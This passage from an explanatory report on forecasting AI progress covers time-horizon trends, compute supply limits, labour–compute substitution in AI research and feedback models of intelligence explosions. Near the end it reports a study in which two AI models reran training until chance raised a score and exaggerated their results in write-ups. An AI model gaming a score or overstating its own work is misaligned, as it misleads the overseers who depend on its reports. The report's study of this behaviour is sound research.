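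Naam's evidence that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the size of the gap. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extended METR curve. If this continues, the delay will get longer every year, and the benchmark curve will have the wrong slope for forecasting AI research. But the evidence covers four months at one company and compares internal data with a reconstructed benchmark, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. The fairest test would be for METR to measure the same models that a company uses internally, over a longer period, with human task times defined the same way in METR's data and the company's.

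## The supply of computing power behind the trend

While METR's time horizons were getting longer, AI companies were multiplying their computing power several-fold a year. Anyone who extends the time horizon trend to 2030 therefore assumes either that there will be enough chips, electricity and money to sustain that growth in compute, or that a shortage won't matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate how much the trend would slow if compute grew more slowly.

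### How compute growth becomes horizon growth

The model has two equations. In the first, the 50% time horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute, which is raw training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. (A stood for the capability of AI in the earlier growth equations, but here it stands for the efficiency of algorithms.) The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how algorithms improve:

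dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Both λ and β are positive.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage rate at which algorithms improve, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate becomes constant once E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Compute has grown so quickly that Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take only months.

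The horizon grows in proportion to the growth of A × C. The constant of proportionality is an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If companies split their research compute between training and experiments in constant shares, C and E both grow at the same rate, g, and

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

The last step relies on the historical record. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

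Based on the paper's data, ε is about 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. With those values, if research compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original figure. If compute only doubles each year, half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 13 to 14 months.

Exponential growth in both compute and time horizons doesn't show that one caused the other. OpenAI's staff also grew over the same period, by about 1.6-fold a year. The causal claim comes from the model's equations, so Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which human researchers were a second input to algorithmic progress. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If companies also hired more slowly when they bought fewer chips, the reduction would be close to the original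 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested one part of the model without relying on trends over time. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same algorithms. They used two model families that come in several sizes, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, but the largest models fell somewhat below the line. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which uses extra compute inefficiently. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

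Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since it comes from two families and the line still bends a little. The test also concerns only the first equation. It provides no evidence that experiment compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress, which the projected delays also depend on.

### The projection under OpenAI's plans

The paper forecasts compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as the news site The Information reported them. It assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the extended trend implies.

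The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose that growth falls to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend would have reached one year later now takes four years, a delay of three, and one that was two years away takes eight, a delay of six. Milestones that the trend reaches before 2028 aren't delayed.

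The bend in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute rises, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

These dates quickly became outdated because the projection started from the seven-month doubling time. At the faster growth rate since 2023, the 50% horizon would reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. But GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and reaching a working month from there would take nearly nine doublings, or about five years at seven months each. A slowdown in 2028 would come in the middle of that period. How much the supply of compute matters to a forecast therefore depends on which milestone the forecaster considers critical and how reliable the AI has to be.

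### No software explosion, by assumption

Fixing experiment compute in the second equation leaves

dA/dt = kA^(1−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 1 − β. Since β is positive, the exponent is always below 1, and the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. No choice of λ and β within the model's limits produces an explosion from better software alone, mainly because better AI never speeds up research in this model. Research labour, whether human or AI, doesn't appear in the equation. Adding human researchers to the equation doesn't change this, since their number grows independently of what AI can do.

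Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only if compute is the real bottleneck, or until a software-only explosion begins. Citing the seven-year delay as evidence against such an explosion would therefore be circular. If AI did supply research labour, A would appear again on the right-hand side and raise the exponent, possibly above 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rejects the model's assumption and concludes there is a good chance that compute bottlenecks won't prevent acceleration.

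The model is still useful against a forecaster who extends METR's curve and says nothing about feedback.

### How fast the supply is growing

The supply of compute is growing fast, though more slowly than at the start of the boom. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip came out and demand surged after ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the further slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips go on sale.

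These figures describe new chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth has to slow toward that rate, because recent additions make up most of the stock.

Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold rise with 2.6-fold growth in computing power. An agent on a long task keeps a lot of text in memory, and its speed often depends on how quickly a chip can move data rather than how quickly it can calculate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold. Faster growth in agent capacity lets companies run more automated researchers, an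 input that Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out, but it does much less to increase the size of training runs.

The leading companies can also grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-supplied developers together used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a combined 20% and those growth rates held for both companies and the world, they would have about 80% after five years. If the world's supply grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that share in a little over three years, around the start of 2029. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up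 fourfold growth would then require investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, when it was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Growth in the leading AI companies' compute spending has not slowed so far. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. However, these sums include the cost of serving customers, and horizon growth in the model depends only on research compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing roughly threefold. The estimate is very uncertain, but if customers bid for chips on that scale, growth in research compute could slow even as total compute kept growing.

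### Chips, power and finance

Each further expansion also takes longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* roughly estimates how long a company must wait for compute at different scales of investment.

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
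| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Every tenfold increase in the scale of computing power adds about a year to the lead time. This slows growth because investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much larger one. At OpenAI's growth rate in mid-2025, about 2.2-fold a year, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035 to account for the longer lead times. Companies can sometimes beat the usual lead times, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. They can also begin applying for permits before the money is in place. By late 2026, the slowdown had not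 appeared at OpenAI, whose spending had grown faster than it did when Epoch AI made this forecast.

Chip production could hold back growth within a year or two, or much later, depending on which part is scarce. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Processor supply becomes a harder limit if the industry needs entirely new factories, because factories started now would not be ready until the early 2030s. The long-run ceiling is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated that chip supply in 2030 would allow a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

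Power and building sites are a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread 1.43 gigawatts of capacity over five sites, working with several developers who already had the grid connections and permits that an empty plot of land lacks. By November 2026, delays affected 5.8 gigawatts of planned capacity in the United States, more than four times the total for those five sites. Such delays usually postpone compute by months or a few years without reducing what the industry can eventually build.

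The same study concludes that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders still lent nearly $50 billion. Most of the debt had some backing from Google or the chip company Broadcom, which profit when Anthropic rents more of their hardware. Lenders provided $4.5 billion of it without a Broadcom guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion.

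Three months later, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, cut its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The reasons were slower growth in new revenue at the leading AI companies, tighter financing and the delayed data centres. If chips account for half of the roughly $1 trillion that companies invested in 2026, spending on them would less than double in four years under this forecast. Chips have provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the computing power sold would still grow, but about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

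Funding therefore looks most likely to become the binding constraint between about 2027 and 2030, depending on revenue. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Constant spending would still add to the stock of compute, so progress would slow rather than stop.

Training runs also face a limit on their length around the same time. Companies have made them about 1.4 times as long each year, which has supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. They would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at its old rate.

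### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

Whitfill and colleagues' derivation requires the horizon to grow at a constant rate, so the acceleration after 2023 doesn't fit it. Growth in compute did not speed up to match. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which it says had used only a small part of training compute, so the compute used for it could grow much faster than the total.

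Such a boost would be temporary. Suppose, for example, that total training compute grows fourfold a year and that reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth soon falls back to the fourfold rate of the total. If reinforcement learning was producing the extra progress, that extra progress should fade too.

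The article, from early 2026, expected growth to slow during that year and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027, though its chart put the return as early as the end of 2026. The gains from the faster period would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace, equivalent to two extra years of progress. The article also concluded that if companies can find a new training method that raises capability without extra compute, progress depends less on compute than the earlier record suggested. This counts against strict proportionality. Whitfill and colleagues could reply that such a discovery is a jump in A, after which the old relationship resumes, but that also implies a slowdown unless new discoveries keep arriving.

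Readers of the article pointed to one sign that the slowdown had already begun. The 80% horizon grew slowly after GPT-4, rapidly while reinforcement learning expanded, and apparently at its earlier, slower rate again after o3. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was far above those of earlier models, but its 80% horizon lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Since the two horizons had previously risen together, some readers suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

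Broader measures showed no slowdown by November 2026. The evidence comes from METR's update that month and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on the index had sped up after companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024, so a return to the old pace should have put new models below the faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 instead scored 174, above that trend and the previous record of 169, but they caution that this is a single data point. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators also found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

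The predicted return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 therefore looks wrong, although the version that puts it in 2027 could still be right. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the earlier acceleration. It may have had more room to grow than the article assumed, or another source of progress may have taken over. The article said that better tools for AI agents and AI's help with research could upset its forecast.

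None of this tests Whitfill and colleagues' central prediction, which is about what happens when compute growth slows. The leading companies' spending on compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year in late 2026, and the projected slowdown is two years away. If the horizon keeps growing at the same pace after compute growth falls, either the model is wrong or AI research has begun to sustain itself, and it won't be possible to tell which from the horizon curve alone.

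## Bottlenecks inside AI research: experiments, labour and judgment

Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown leaves out research labour. A model that includes it has to specify how much a company would gain from having a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute for their experiments. The gain depends on how well labour can replace compute and on whether AI can do every part of a researcher's job.

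### How a model represents a bottleneck

A production function is an equation that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Many models of AI research combine labour L and compute K like this:

R = [wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is effective research effort and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

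Suppose that labour, compute and output all start at 1, with equal weights. Automated researchers then multiply labour while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.998 | 2 |
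| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With perfect substitutes, output is the average of the two inputs, (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. At an elasticity of 1, it is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. At 0.5, it is 2/(1 + 1/10), or about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it past 2 while the other input stays at 1.

Any elasticity below 1 creates a ceiling, but the ceiling's height depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when the elasticity σ is 0.5 and 512 when it is 0.9. Showing that labour and compute are complements, meaning that the elasticity is below 1, is therefore not enough to show that compute will stop an acceleration early.

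The same mathematics applies to the tasks that make up research. Tadepalli treats them as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output, but the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. For example, suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, AI does its tasks at negligible cost, and the human researchers all move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise at most fourfold if half the tasks still need people, and at most a hundredfold if a tenth do. This is why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

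A single labour-compute elasticity also can't distinguish between shortages of experiment, inference and training compute, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as separate bottlenecks.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy applied these methods to the whole path from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It treats takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run.

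Davidson started with a simple model in which AI contributes nothing to research. Effective compute grows about threefold a year on average, and takeoff lasts eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Letting AI take over tasks in research and the wider economy shortens it to five, so the feedback from AI to research more than halves the length of takeoff in the best-guess case. When Davidson ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median fell to about three years.

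The model uses a production function with limited substitution between tasks, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gain from automating the others. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the economy. A task counts as automatable only if organisations could profitably switch to AI within a year and there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

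The table gives the length of takeoff in years, first from the simulations and then in Davidson's own judgment.

| Chance that takeoff is at least this short | Whole economy, simulated | Whole economy, judged | AI research tasks, simulated | AI research tasks, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
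| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

"AI research tasks" here covers software and hardware research. Davidson widened the simulated ranges by eye because the model leaves out sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it. The model also leaves out data as an input.

Some of Davidson's inputs now look too cautious. Davidson assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency about once a year, but by early 2025 they were improving about threefold a year. Effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year, compared with about fivefold at the start of the simple version of Davidson's model. At tenfold a year, effective compute would cross the 10,000-fold gap in four years without any further help from AI. However, Davidson expected growth to slow once the largest training runs used much of the world's chip supply,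 which may happen around 2029.

In 2023 Davidson could only infer from the size of the AI market that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Researchers have since tried to measure several quantities his model had to assume, including how far research labour can replace compute.

### Labour against compute

Whitfill and Wu start from an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

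F is the production function described above and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, L grows with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

If labour and compute are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ exceeds 1. If they are complements, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and an explosion requires φ itself to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high φ implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

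They estimated the elasticity, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimizes its research costs, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

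The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments on the scale of its largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

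A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay constant while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company's frontier models and research compute both grow a hundredfold. If we count raw compute, its price relative to labour fell tenfold and the amount per researcher rose a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 2. If we count frontier experiments instead, each one uses a hundred times as much compute and therefore costs ten times as much, but the number per researcher hasn't changed, so the elasticity is 0.

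Neither version is clearly right. If raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the data for the second version are very weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

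The first estimate also varies with the data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and another way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, though an elasticity below 1 means that compute and labour are complements rather than substitutes. The practical difference may be small, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 still lets labour alone raise output roughly 300-fold.

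Better records would help, above all records of how each company has split its compute between research and training over time. It would also help to know whether better researchers can learn as much from smaller experiments. If they can, labour replaces compute even when the final test has to be large. The most direct evidence would come from randomised trials that gave research teams different amounts of compute and compared their results. Whitfill and Wu plan to run trials to measure the elasticity.

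### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are poor substitutes for large ones if their results don't carry over. Some algorithms are scale-dependent: they help little or even do harm in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. In Davidson's hypothetical numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

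Algorithms that help more at larger scales of compute can make forecasts of a software explosion too optimistic. Many of these forecasts depend on r, the returns to research, which forecasters often estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then makes its training runs a thousand times larger, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the extra compute. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would hardly grow, so that part of the gain would be missing.

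Davidson argues the error is probably small. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, efficiency appears to have risen about 3.3-fold. For a fair estimate, the company should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

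This lowers the growth of efficiency on a logarithmic scale, and with it r, by about a quarter, which would matter if r were only slightly above 1. But the numbers are again invented, and the error shrinks when companies measure progress more often. If training compute grows fourfold a year and a company compares algorithms every three months, compute grows only 1.4-fold between comparisons. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months and calls on them to publish the results, including how new algorithms perform at the older scale.

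This correction concerns the size of the gains, but finding the algorithms may be a separate problem. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, considers what scale dependence means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. These researchers could easily reject, based on small tests, a method that would have worked in the company's largest training run. If many valuable methods are like this, the version of Whitfill and Wu's model based on frontier experiments is closer to the truth.

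### From faster coding to faster research

Research labour is a mix of tasks, and AI has sped up coding more than most of the others. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what a large increase in code output implies for the value of a researcher's work. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

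Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else. At an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, the labour uplift is

8^0.5 = 2.8

Changing the elasticity barely changes this result. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding. For them to produce eight times as much code in that reduced time, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast. The time freed for other work gives an uplift of 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, AI has made it only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91. The results agree this closely partly by luck, because agreement is strongest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is near the eightfold rise used here.

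The observed increase also rules out an extreme bottleneck. If code and other work had to be combined in fixed proportions, code output could have at most doubled, however fast AI made coding. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, however. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, code for tasks where they could use AI was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as code for tasks where they could not. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page showing a project's progress. But AI probably helps with more than coding, and a 1.3-fold speedup in everything else would raise the basic estimate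 from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Research as a whole speeds up by less, because compute hasn't become more productive in the same way. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. But this formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, and Whitfill and Wu were unable to establish what that elasticity is. If it were 0.5, with the same weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make research only 1.6 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 11.

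METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 2026, measured such effects directly. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The design avoids counting lines of code, but it compares two AI models with each other, and the participants knew exactly which number they had to improve.

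### Judgment

Much of research has no score to improve. Researchers have to choose which ideas to test, decide what would count as good evidence and recognise when to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work, using questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect shifts in the data given to models that work with spreadsheet-like tables. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

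Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, separate credits for experiments and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on the usual scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got 2 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reproduced their results with a single script. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

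The trouble began when those ideas ran into setbacks. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests, and spent the rest of the week defending the claim that no good method existed. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious weaknesses in the drafts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

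Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent also made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The original agent software is therefore less likely to have caused the failure.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and the team has released its logs and reviews for others to check. The scores are low enough that moderate bias probably didn't decide the outcome. It is harder to know how far the result extends to other kinds of research, particularly work that improves an existing method step by step.

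*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test with a more objective standard of success. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method.

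GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also made training much slower, and it achieved only 15% of the gain when training times were similar. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues saw no comparable deception in their experiments, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

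Lack of original ideas can't explain the whole result, because carrying out a known idea well enough to get its full benefit was evidently difficult too. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human method but still didn't match its performance. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

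Epoch AI's test sets a high bar because it compares AI models with a human method that had already succeeded and been published. Many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, so a fair estimate of the gap between models and human researchers would require giving humans the same task and budget. The test also covers only one invention, though Owen and Bye expect to repeat it on others. They note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

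Judgment may become easier to automate. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study noticed many of the faults that human experts considered most serious, though they listed them among minor ones. A reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward signal to train better AI researchers by reinforcement learning. But both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

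Research could speed up a great deal even if people still had to supply the judgment. If judgment took a tenth of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, the same staff could direct ten times as many projects, provided they had the compute to run them. The gain would be much smaller if they also had to check every result for the kind of exaggeration that Epoch AI found. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures, which AI already does much better.

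## When AI-driven research would keep accelerating

If AI could do every part of a researcher's job, including the parts that need judgment, progress would jump, because a company could run far more automated researchers than it has human ones. Progress might then slow down. Better AI adds research effort, but each discovery leaves harder ones to be made. Whether a fast takeoff follows depends on which effect is larger and on how long each round of improvement takes.

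### The feedback equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ again allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The positive exponent β again represents ideas getting harder to find, so growth slows if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially.

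The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how recent work applies this equation to AI. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that a stock of compute C supplies C × A units of research labour. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of

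p = 1 + λ − β

In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown, the exponent was 1 − β, which is always below 1. The exponent here adds λ because AI now does the research, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

Forecasters usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast, just as it did with experiment compute in the slowdown model. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of A, and

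r = λ/β

Since β is positive, r and p are each above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Away from that threshold they differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so the two are easy to confuse.

The returns determine whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), but only 7% less if λ is 0.6.

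Critics disagree about whether the equation makes an explosion look too easy or too hard. Ord points out that better software in this model reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers but never makes them smarter, and treats the model as something of a lower bound, since real AI could improve in both ways. Tadepalli objects that the model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

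### Estimates of the returns to research

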